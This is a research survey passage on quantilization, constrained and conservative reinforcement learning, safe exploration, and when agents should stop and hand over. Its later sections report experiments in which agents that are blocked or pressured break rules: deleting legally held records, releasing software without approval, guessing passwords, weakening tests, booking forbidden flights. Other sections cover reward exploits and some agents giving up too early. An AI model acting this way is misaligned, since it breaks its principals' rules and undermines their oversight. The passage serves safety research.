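Estimating the rate of rare harm takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that damage occurs in at most one attempt in a million, an engineer would need about three million attempts without damage. After 30,000 such attempts, the engineer could claim only a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and q = 0.01 would then limit the chance of damage to 1%. If the reference policy causes damage once in 100 attempts, q = 0.01 guarantees nothing. Removing permissions that the task doesn't need lowers the rate of known harms, so the bound is needed mainly for unknown ones.

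Hidden benefits cause a less obvious problem. Carey divides the value of an action into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Suppose the reference policy's hidden part averages at least −k. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer loses at most k/q to it. If it can be as high as b, the possible loss grows to

k/q + (1/q − 1)·b.

With k = 0.01, q = 0.1 and b = 1, this is 9.1 instead of 0.1. The average may look harmless only because large benefits cancel large harms, and the quantilizer might pick the harmful actions. With no limit on hidden benefits or harms, only an exact copy of the reference policy has a guarantee. The post *when to use quantilization* argues that this is the right model for fully general autonomous tasks, where actions can have complex effects far in the future. For a narrower task, an engineer can count harms separately instead of subtracting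 them from benefits. The basic bound then applies to the harms, though the quantilizer may still lose some benefits.

An agent might also escape the limit by building another system. MIRI points out that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result, whereas a quantilizer will avoid this if it is very unlikely under the reference policy. But it would not be very unlikely under a reference policy based on programmers' work, because programmers often write and run automatic searches. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizing among the decision rules that tend to favor larger sets of options, so drawing at random doesn't remove the incentive to gain power.

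### Repeated choices

MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose damage requires three steps: finding an administrator password, logging in with it and deleting the data. If the reference policy has a 1% chance of taking each step once it has taken the previous one, it completes all three once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.01 could take every step with certainty if those steps scored well. Quantilizing a single step can make damage up to 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, and quantilizing each of n steps raises that limit to (1/q)^n.

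Drawing whole attempts avoids this, and with q = 0.01 it limits the damage to 1 in 10,000. An agent that chose step by step over 100 steps would need q = 0.955 at each step to keep the same overall factor. It could then discard only the worst 4.5% of its options each time, which leaves little room for improvement.

On separate tasks, the risks add up instead of multiplying. An agent that draws one whole attempt with q = 0.01 on each of 1,000 tasks causes at most 0.1 damaging actions on average. But the factors multiply again if an engineer trains the model on its selected attempts and makes the result the new reference policy. Three such rounds with q = 0.1 can make an action 1,000 times as likely as at the start.

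### The cost in performance

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring fraction q of recordings of people playing.

| Task | Score | What the designer wanted | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reach the goal quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
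| Video Pinball | Game score | High score without trapping the ball | 380 |

Agents that maximized the score exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than these agents on every task. But plain imitation of all the recordings was a stronger baseline, and only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so the paper's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines is too broad.

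Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, yet quantilization did not do best there. One possible reason is that the top 1% of Video Pinball recordings is only four recordings, which is very little data for training a neural network. For Hopper, it is about 38. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a quantilizer will beat imitation on a particular task.

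Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect quantilizers and satisficers to lose too much performance to be worthwhile, because these designs restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. They cite no experiment for this. The repair example suggests that the loss depends on how often the reference policy already succeeds. If the tests pass only honest fixes, q = 0.1 loses no performance on the ordinary task, while even q = 0.01 fails 99% of the time on the stuck task.

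The objection is stronger for long tasks. If the reference policy gets 90% of steps right, q = 0.01 raises its success rate on a 50-step task from 0.5% to 52%. But the same policy completes a 200-step task only about once in 1.4 billion attempts, so q = 0.01 hardly helps. A reference policy that gets 99% of steps right completes the 200-step task 13% of the time, and q = 0.1 would be enough to succeed every time. But a better reference policy usually requires more training, and someone would have to measure its rate of damage again.

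Shah and colleagues also describe the intuition behind limited optimization: finding an exploit takes more optimization pressure than finding the intended behavior. The opposite is true in the stuck task, where exploits are ten times as common as honest fixes. A quantilizer can still limit rare damage on such a task, but it needs a better grader to produce mostly honest fixes.

Carey's tests and those by Everitt and colleagues used simple games and grids, and Shah and colleagues noted in 2025 that most designs for limiting optimization had not been tested in frontier AI systems. The exception they give trains an agent on an overseer's approval of each step and ignores later results, so a coding agent gains nothing by writing easy tests for its own later code. Testing a quantilizer on a language model would be fairly simple. Researchers could draw 1,000 attempts in an isolated environment,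 pick one at random from the ten that score highest, and compare the rate of exploits with the rate under best-of-100 sampling. The results might not carry over to training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a small worked example to show that the location of a scoring error affects which behavior each method favors, whether the method trains the model, selects among its outputs or revises its prompts.

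### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

A quantilizer still treats a higher score as better. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that instead tries to bring its average result into a chosen range, called an aspiration. One example is to buy a total of ten apples and oranges for at most one euro each.

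With a single measure, the agent works backward from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest average totals it can reach from each state. It can then choose an action freely and, if necessary, balance it with another. Suppose the target is 10, the chosen action leads to a total of at least 12, and another action leads to at most 8. If the agent takes each action half the time, aiming for 12 after the first and 8 after the second, it averages 10. It repeats this at every step with an updated target.

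Dima and colleagues prove that the average falls in the range if the target is achievable. The proof requires a complete model of a finite environment in which no state recurs, and they report only preliminary results for agents that learn. The guarantee covers only the average, so the agent in the example can satisfy it without ever getting a total of 10.

Because the agent is free to choose among actions, it can also follow safety rules, such as preferring actions that stay close to a default policy or avoiding states from which it could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these safety measures too. They suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions also protects against harm, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This argument fails if many adequate actions are harmful, and it provides no bound like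 1/q.

If an agent aims for a target range, a flat score within that range is no reason to search harder, because the task is finished. If the score is below the range, the agent may take more risks. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes this pattern in animals, which tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to get less food than they need, and reliable ones when they expect enough. An agent built this way could keep taking risks to reach an impossible target, and when progress stalls, people often don't know whether the target is achievable.

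Aspirations can also cover several measures at once. An engineer could ask for at least a 90% chance of a repair and at most a 0.01% chance of damage. If it is possible to meet both targets together, the method by Dima and colleagues can do so, but only for kinds of damage that the engineer has defined and the model of the environment predicts. The quantilizer's bound doesn't require a definition of damage, but it does require a reference policy that rarely causes damage.

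## Constrained and conservative reinforcement learning

A quantilizer limits every kind of damage at once, but it rarely solves a stuck task. If an engineer can measure a particular kind of damage, constrained reinforcement learning can limit that damage directly and leave the policy free in other respects. Its standard model is the constrained decision process, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with added costs and a limit on each. With a single cost, training should

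maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the average total reward and average total cost under policy π, and d is the limit.

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests, and the cost is the number of files it changes outside its working folder. If the average cost is limited to d = 0.1, the agent may change at most one such file per ten attempts on average. A high enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty, but an average cost above d violates the constraint however high the reward is.

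### Finding the right penalty

Training usually enforces the limit by putting a price on cost. The policy maximizes

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d),

where the price λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each policy update, the training program adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The table shows three updates with invented costs, η = 5 and a starting price of zero.

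| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 |

With a multiplier of 1.1, an attempt that passes the tests but changes one outside file scores 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, less than a harmless failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same method can control entropy. The multiplier is then the weight of the entropy bonus.

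A fixed penalty is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty of 1, the robot heavily violated the safety constraint, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

Fixed penalties are even less predictable in GRPO. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard problem fail the tests, and one of them changes an outside file. If the penalty is part of the reward, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot-control models, normalizes reward and cost separately and combines them using the multiplier λ. The cost then contributes −2.47λ, so λ still controls the size of the penalty when every attempt fails. SafeDojo also runs its practice attempts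 in a learned simulation, where mistakes cause no real damage.

### Reading the multiplier at a plateau

Once training has settled, λ is roughly the extra reward from raising the limit d by one unit. Suppose the coding agent knows two methods. One passes the tests 60% of the time and never changes an outside file. The other passes 80% of the time and changes 0.4 outside files per attempt. With d = 0.1, the agent can use the second method a quarter of the time and pass 65% of the time overall. λ settles around 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so raising d by 0.02 would raise the pass rate by about one percentage point.

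Here the limit is holding progress back. More exploration helps only if it finds a method with a better trade-off between passing and cost. If d were 0.5, the agent could use the riskier method every time. The multiplier would be zero, and a plateau at 80% would have another cause, such as a local optimum or a noisy grader.

A zero multiplier is evidence only about behavior the policy has tried. If an agent has never found an administrator password, the multiplier for the constraint against misusing one is zero, even if every remaining solution requires that misuse. The multiplier can also be zero early in training because it started there and has had little time to rise.

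If the multiplier never stops rising, the limit may be impossible to meet. Suppose the lowest cost the policy can reach is 0.15. With d = 0.1 and η = 5, the multiplier rises by 0.25 at every update. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the multiplier below a fixed maximum. If the multiplier stays at that maximum, the limit may again be impossible to meet, and it may no longer hold. The paper tests its algorithm's convergence using a 70-million-parameter language model, with a separate seven-billion-parameter model to score how harmful each answer is.

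The multiplier measures gains in the grader's score, so a positive value doesn't justify loosening the limit automatically. If the extra passes had the same mix as on the stuck repair task, ten out of eleven would be exploits. Someone has to judge whether the extra passes are real and worth the extra cost.

### Constrained policy optimization

The multiplier always lags because it changes only after the policy has incurred the cost. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the limit. At each update, CPO uses attempts by the current policy to estimate how a new policy would change reward and cost. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. It calculates a new multiplier for each update instead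 of adjusting the old one.

If the program solves this problem exactly, the new policy's true cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later steps count, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choices make in any state. The guarantee can be very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the added term is 1,400ε, so even ε = 0.001 would allow a cost 1.4 above the limit.

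CPO did much better than this bound in simulations. The researchers trained a point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in circles. They also trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every case, while the ordinary multiplier method often overshot or undershot. With the ordinary method, the four-legged robot roughly kept to the limit until it learned to run, around update 350. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could respond.

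The same thing can happen when a stalled search breaks through. If the policy stays below the limit during the plateau, the multiplier falls to zero, so the penalty is lowest just as the policy starts doing something new. Suppose η is 0.1 and the new behavior changes 0.5 outside files per attempt. The multiplier then rises by 0.04 per update and takes 25 updates to reach 1. With 64 attempts per update, the agent changes about 800 outside files in that time. An engineer could keep the multiplier above some minimum before raising the pressure, but that can reduce reward. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000, the point mass stayed within the limit but could earn much less.

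CPO can still break the limit because it solves each update only approximately. When it does, it makes an update that only reduces cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) warns that such a recovery is often difficult and may not always work. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues created a safety margin by adding the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, which almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

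### What a cost limit leaves open

A limit on average cost can fail to prevent rare disasters. Suppose deleting customer data has a cost of 100 and happens once in a million attempts. Its average cost is 0.0001, so with a limit of d = 0.01, the policy could make deletions 100 times as likely without exceeding the limit. Training would also be unlikely to reveal the original risk. A run of 300 updates with 64 attempts each has only a 2% chance of including a deletion, and without one, the risk doesn't affect the multiplier.

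*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses stricter limits. A chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds a threshold. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst attempts. The deletion has an average cost of 0.1 over the worst 0.1% of attempts, so it counts 1,000 times as much toward a CVaR limit as toward a limit on the ordinary average. State-wise constraints set a limit for every state the agent enters. All of these still depend on cost estimates, which are poor for events that never occurred in training.

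A constraint also doesn't cover harm that nobody measures. For example, an agent that changes no outside files can still send a password to a stranger. Penalizing only the measured harm may push the policy toward unmeasured harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective defined by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Under those conditions, specifying a safe objective would take an impractically large amount of information. The paper also gives conditions under which limiting the agent's capabilities avoids catastrophe and still allows valuable results.

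These gaps are a reason to keep checking actions after training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, notes that constrained policies may still propose unsafe actions. Constrained training makes such proposals less common, so a runtime check intervenes less often. Shah and colleagues list "shields", which check whether an action is safe, among the remedies for AI mistakes.

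### Limiting exploration itself

An agent that learns which actions are harmful only by taking them will do some damage while it learns. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a puzzle called Island Navigation, which tests whether an agent can stay out of the water during training. The agent observes its distance from the nearest water at every step, so it could learn to keep away without ever falling in. Standard exploration by random actions does not prevent it from falling in.

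An agent can't directly measure how close it is to most real dangers. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the basic obstacle as learning which actions are catastrophic without trying them. If one unknown action is extremely good and another extremely bad, an agent with no other information can't tell which to avoid. Every method of safe exploration therefore needs an assumption that supplies the missing information.

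SafeOpt assumes that similar choices have similar results. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed it for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. The algorithm looks for the setting x with the highest value f(x) and tries only settings that it believes have f(x) ≥ h, the safety threshold. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and classifies a new setting x′ as safe if some safe x satisfies

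ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is a cautious estimate of f(x) and L is the fastest rate at which f can change. SafeOpt then tests the most uncertain safe setting among those that might be the best or might reveal further safe ones.

If h = 0, L = 2, and f is at least 3 at setting 1, then every setting up to 2.5 is safe. If tests show that f is at least 1 at setting 2.5, the safe range extends to 3. If f falls below zero at 3.2 and a much better peak lies at 5, SafeOpt never reaches that peak from this starting point.

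Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and eventually finds one within ε of the best setting it can safely reach. The proof also assumes a known bound on how complicated f is. The search can stop when too little uncertainty remains to justify more tests. If the result is still poor, a person could establish a new safe starting point by other means. The method is harder to use with coding agents because changing one character in a command can change what the command deletes.

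Conservative bandits instead assume that the system can afford some losses. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it must learn. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new versions of its website without ever losing more than 10% of the revenue it would have earned from the current version. Let μ₀ be the average reward of the default option and α the fraction the company can afford to lose. After t rounds, the exploration budget is

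Z_t = total expected reward so far − (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

The algorithm tries another option only if, by a cautious estimate, the budget will stay at or above zero. Otherwise it uses the default. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each use of the default adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying an option that might earn nothing could use up 0.45, so the algorithm must first use the default nine times. If an option turns out to earn 0.6, it adds 0.15 per round, which allows more exploration.

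Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm stays within the budget at all times. The constraint adds a loss of at most about K/(αμ₀) times a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of alternatives. Halving the permitted loss therefore doubles this bound. They also prove that, apart from the logarithmic factor, no algorithm can avoid a loss of this size in the worst case.

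The guarantee assumes that average rewards are never negative and that a bad choice has no lasting effect. If one trial could do 1,000 units of damage, the system in this example would need about 20,000 default rounds to build up enough budget for it. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that when actions change the agent's situation, returning to the default may not refill the budget immediately. For example, after an agent deletes a configuration file, its default policy may fail too.

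Pessimistic methods assign low values to actions with little evidence behind them. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns from a fixed record of past attempts. It adds a penalty that lowers the estimated values of actions in general but raises those of actions in the record, so an estimation error is less likely to make an untested action look good. With a strong enough penalty and a good enough record, the method avoids overestimating the value of its own policy.

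SPIBB, which Romain Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the baseline policy's probability for any action that appears fewer than N times in a given state, and chooses freely only among the other actions. With high probability, the new policy is not much worse than the baseline, and the guarantee gets tighter as N grows. If N is 20 and one in 10,000 of the baseline's attempts includes the action that leads to a fix, the engineer would need about 200,000 attempts before SPIBB could start to favor that action.

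| Method | What it relies on | Can it stay stuck forever? |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A safe starting point and a limit on how fast safety changes | Yes, if unsafe settings block the way to the best one |
| Conservative bandits | A default with positive reward, and affordable losses | No. The default keeps refilling the budget |
| CQL | A record that contains good actions | Yes, if the record lacks them and nobody adds new data |
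| SPIBB | A baseline that takes good actions, and states that recur | Yes, if the baseline never takes them |

### The curiosity theorem

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap can meet this standard, because nothing better is possible from inside the trap.

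The theorem is that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which it has no recognizable opportunity to cause it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself has lost much of its ability to act.

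The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying every sequence of actions, however often that sequence has failed. Suppose it tries one sequence 50 times and then never again. Another possible environment would have looked exactly the same so far, but would give maximum reward forever after the 51st try. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be optimal in every environment. If each try of some sequence has at least a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving three million tries is at most 5%, and this chance falls toward zero as the tries continue.

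The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It doesn't apply to a training run of fixed length or to an agent that may give up. But it does mean that no one can guarantee both that an agent will eventually overcome every plateau in every environment and that its exploration will be safe.

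Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent gets 0 from it at step 100, the chance that it will never give a reward rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stop, even though the action might start giving 1 at step 101 and stopping can leave the agent with the lower reward forever.

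### Leaving new actions to a mentor

An agent can explore more safely if a trusted mentor takes the unfamiliar actions. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent considers many possible models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Suppose it has three models and two possible actions, with these expected values.

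| World model | Agent's belief | Familiar action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.6 | 0 |

On average, the new action is worth 0.818, so an ordinary agent takes it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first two models and takes the familiar action, because the new one could be worth only 0.1. With β = 0.8, it considers only the first model and takes the new action.

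The agent lets the mentor act for a step if every action has a worst-case value of zero. It also does so at random, but only when the mentor would do better under a plausible model. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.

Their safety theorem covers any event that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, even if no designer has thought of it. For each such event, one model matches the true world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. No observation before the event can refute this model. If β is high enough to include the model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or leaves the choice to the mentor. The proof resembles that of the curiosity theorem, in which an untested action might bring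 maximum reward forever.

The probability that the agent never causes the event before it has happened is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is the initial weight of the model with the zero-reward ending, relative to the true one. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Nobody knows how to compute such an agent for a complex environment.

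The theorem does not distinguish harmful new actions from useful ones. If a stalled task requires a simple action that nobody has taken, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave that action to the mentor. The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing good familiar actions more consistently. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between a good action and a worse one, the agent learns to choose the good one more than half the time.

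*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler agent. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs allow for a large loss, −L. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan that it believes could bring that loss. It defers to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times. Over T steps, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3). Only a mentor can trigger a simple event for the first time.

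The agent needs its mentors less over time, but the decline can be slow. In the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyze, a random handover starts with probability t^(−1/3) at step t and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, mentors would still choose about 70% of actions around step one million and about 26% around step one billion. These settings make the proof work, so a practical system might need less help.

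Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show why it is hard for an algorithm to do without a mentor's help. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so a 99.99% chance per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting with no catastrophic risk, the rate of questions can fall toward zero.

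*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to environments where actions have lasting effects. The agent applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so both its lost reward and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than time. For a coding agent, someone would still have to define similarity so that a command that lists files doesn't count as similar to one that deletes them.

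## Deciding when an agent should stop and hand over

An agent that defers to a mentor does so because its design requires it. Most working agents have no such requirement, and their developers train and instruct them to finish tasks. If a task can't be finished within the rules, extra effort can't produce an honest success. The agent can then stop and say so, or it can break a rule to finish or fake the result.

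### What an instruction to keep going does

Lee and colleagues tested agents on three office tasks in which a documented rule makes the user's instruction impossible to carry out:

- **Retention:** The agent must shrink a store of records to a size limit. Deleting everything it may delete isn't enough, and the remaining records are under a legal hold.
- **Release:** The agent must put new software into production, but the release manager has not given the required approval.
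- **Sharing:** The agent must send a partner a customer list that includes people whose data the privacy policy does not allow it to share.

The agent could always stop, report the conflict and leave everything intact. Automatic checks of the final state counted the violations, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgment.

To make the agents more persistent, the researchers added an instruction not to stop until the task was done. Whenever an agent tried to stop early, the software sent it a message to keep going, up to six times. Each of four models attempted each task 16 times with this pressure and 16 times without it. The overall violation rate was 29.2% without the pressure and 58.3% with it.

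| Task | Three open models, without pressure | Three open models, with pressure | GPT-5.6 Luna, without pressure | GPT-5.6 Luna, with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 18.8% | 56.2% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Release | 66.7% | 97.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing | 31.2% | 52.1% | 0% | 12.5% |

Only the added text differed between the two conditions, which is good evidence that the text caused the increase. Even the lower rates were measured under some pressure, because every model already had instructions from the agent software to keep working until the task was complete.

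The same pressure also raised the share of runs in which the open models submitted a valid solution, from 60.0% to 78.9% on ten hard optimization problems. Lee and colleagues attribute this to more checking, not better search. Solution quality rose from 0.650 with no reminders to 0.780 with six, but leveled off by the fourth. They don't report how violations grew with each reminder, so it is unclear whether a limit of four would have been safer.

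In other runs with the same pressure, a scripted user replied each time the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop. The table gives the violation rates for the three open models.

| User | Violations |
|---|---|
| No user | 68.8% |
| Silent | 47.2% |
| Tells the agent to continue | 48.6% |
| Expresses trust and tells the agent to handle it | 65.3% |
| Asks whether the agent is confident in its last action, and why | 41.7% |

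The questions contained no hint about the rule, yet they brought the violation rate close to the 38.9% that these models had without the added pressure. The rate was much lower with the questioning user than with the trusting one, but only about six points lower than with the silent and agreeing users, a difference that could be chance in samples of this size. Questions made no difference on the sharing task, where the rate was 33.3% with both the questioning user and the trusting one. All the runs with a user included a pause for approval before the agent's first change, so the silent user's result may partly reflect that pause.

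When no user was present, asking an agent to note the basis for each decision lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4% across three of the models. With a user who questioned the agent, the rate was 25.0%. One of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, kept notes in every run but broke the rules as often as before.

The experiment uses three tasks, one commercial model and scripted users. It also relies on instructions to make the model persist, while developers often train models to persist, so the size of the effect may differ in deployed systems.

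### What agents do once they know they are blocked

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, who described the agent that could not edit a read-only folder, studied the timing of such failures. They built their benchmark, ImpasseBench, by taking 102 software repair tasks that agents could solve and adding 12 kinds of obstacle, which require different responses.

| Kind of obstacle | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
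| Persistent barrier | The source folder is read-only | Hand over |
| Testing is blocked | The agent can't read the test files | Finish the repair and report that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | A tool fails once or twice | Try again |
| Nothing to repair | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report the mismatch |

For each lasting obstacle, the researchers specified what evidence an agent needs. If a software package is missing, for example, the agent must have seen an error message and also tried and failed to install or download the package. A program then found the step at which each run met this standard.

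Eight models worked on the tasks with a limit of 80 steps, once with ordinary tools and once with an extra tool for handing over to a person, for a total of 19,371 runs. In 98.6% of the runs where agents without the extra tool met a persistent barrier, they had enough evidence to justify stopping, on average after 7.5 steps, but they usually continued.

| Behavior at persistent barriers | Without the handover tool | With it |
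|---|---|---|
| Tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of that evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that exhausted the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents without the tool could already end honestly by marking their work as unverified. The tool made handing over an explicit option, and it came with instructions to use it for persistent problems. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

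Unsafe requests included guessing passwords, trying to read protected credentials and weakening existing tests. At persistent barriers, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was blocked, so a monitor that recognized the evidence could have stepped in before any of them. The scoring partly accounts for this order, because the evidence often includes the failure of routine remedies, which agents tend to try first. But if unsafe requests had been spread evenly over an average run, about one in six would have come before the agent had that evidence.

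Unsafe requests also came mostly from a few models. Without the handover tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of these runs, while no other model exceeded 4.2%. With the tool, 29 runs still contained an unsafe request, and 24 of those runs came from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A handover tool can also make an agent give up too soon. In ten runs, agents met a temporary fault that cleared after two failed calls, and handed over without having changed any code. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

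Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only 19.7% of runs with persistent barriers. It rarely exhausted its budget, because it usually submitted its work as unverified. This is fairly safe, but it doesn't ask anyone to fix the obstacle.

For this model, the researchers added a monitor that watched for combinations of events, such as a denied edit together with a folder that belongs to the administrator and a refused request to change its permissions. When it detected such a combination, the monitor reminded the agent to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed handover form. In a test on 102 new tasks, a script removed the obstacle after each accepted handover so that the agent could resume. The monitor raised the rate of handovers at persistent barriers from 16.3% to 42.5% and the rate of completed repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks without obstacles, the success rate hardly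 changed (50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it).

### Urgency and forgotten rules

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents urgent goals that conflicted with strict rules. In one example, an agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9:00 without a plane. It searched for trains, found that even the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight as an exception. When the conflict was the same but there was no urgency, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

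The researchers adapted three existing benchmarks and added a medical scenario. They measured the share of applicable rules that agents followed and the share of runs that succeeded.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.609 | 0.690 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
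| Llama 3 70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | 0.131 | 0.092 |

All five models followed fewer rules under pressure, but success rose for only two, so the results don't support a general claim that agents gain by breaking rules. The success measure is also hard to interpret because it counts both goals reached by breaking rules and justified refusals of impossible tasks.

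Asking GPT-4o to criticize its own plan before acting didn't help. It followed 0.529 of the rules under high pressure, compared with 0.545 without the self-criticism. Shielding the planning part of the agent from urgent messages and tool failures raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.468 to 0.558 but made little difference to GPT-4o. Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning makes the problem worse because it helps models justify violations. Five models, all from 2025 or earlier, are thin evidence for that, and GPT-4o was both a test subject and the judge of the justifications.

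*Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) restates these results and adds a theory that defines pressure as the ratio of the work still required to the resources left. In this theory, an agent breaks a rule when the pressure exceeds its internal penalty for doing so. The paper presents its equations as conceptual abstractions and adds no independent evidence for the effect.

Other experiments suggest that urgency matters less if the agent still has a permitted way to finish. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five models 1,800 times on simulated tasks that could always be finished within the rules. They varied urgency, whether the rules remained in the agent's context (the text it can see), and whether an unauthorized action was available. Violations were common only when the rules were missing from the context and an unauthorized action was available. Under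 those conditions, agents committed a violation in 55% of runs.

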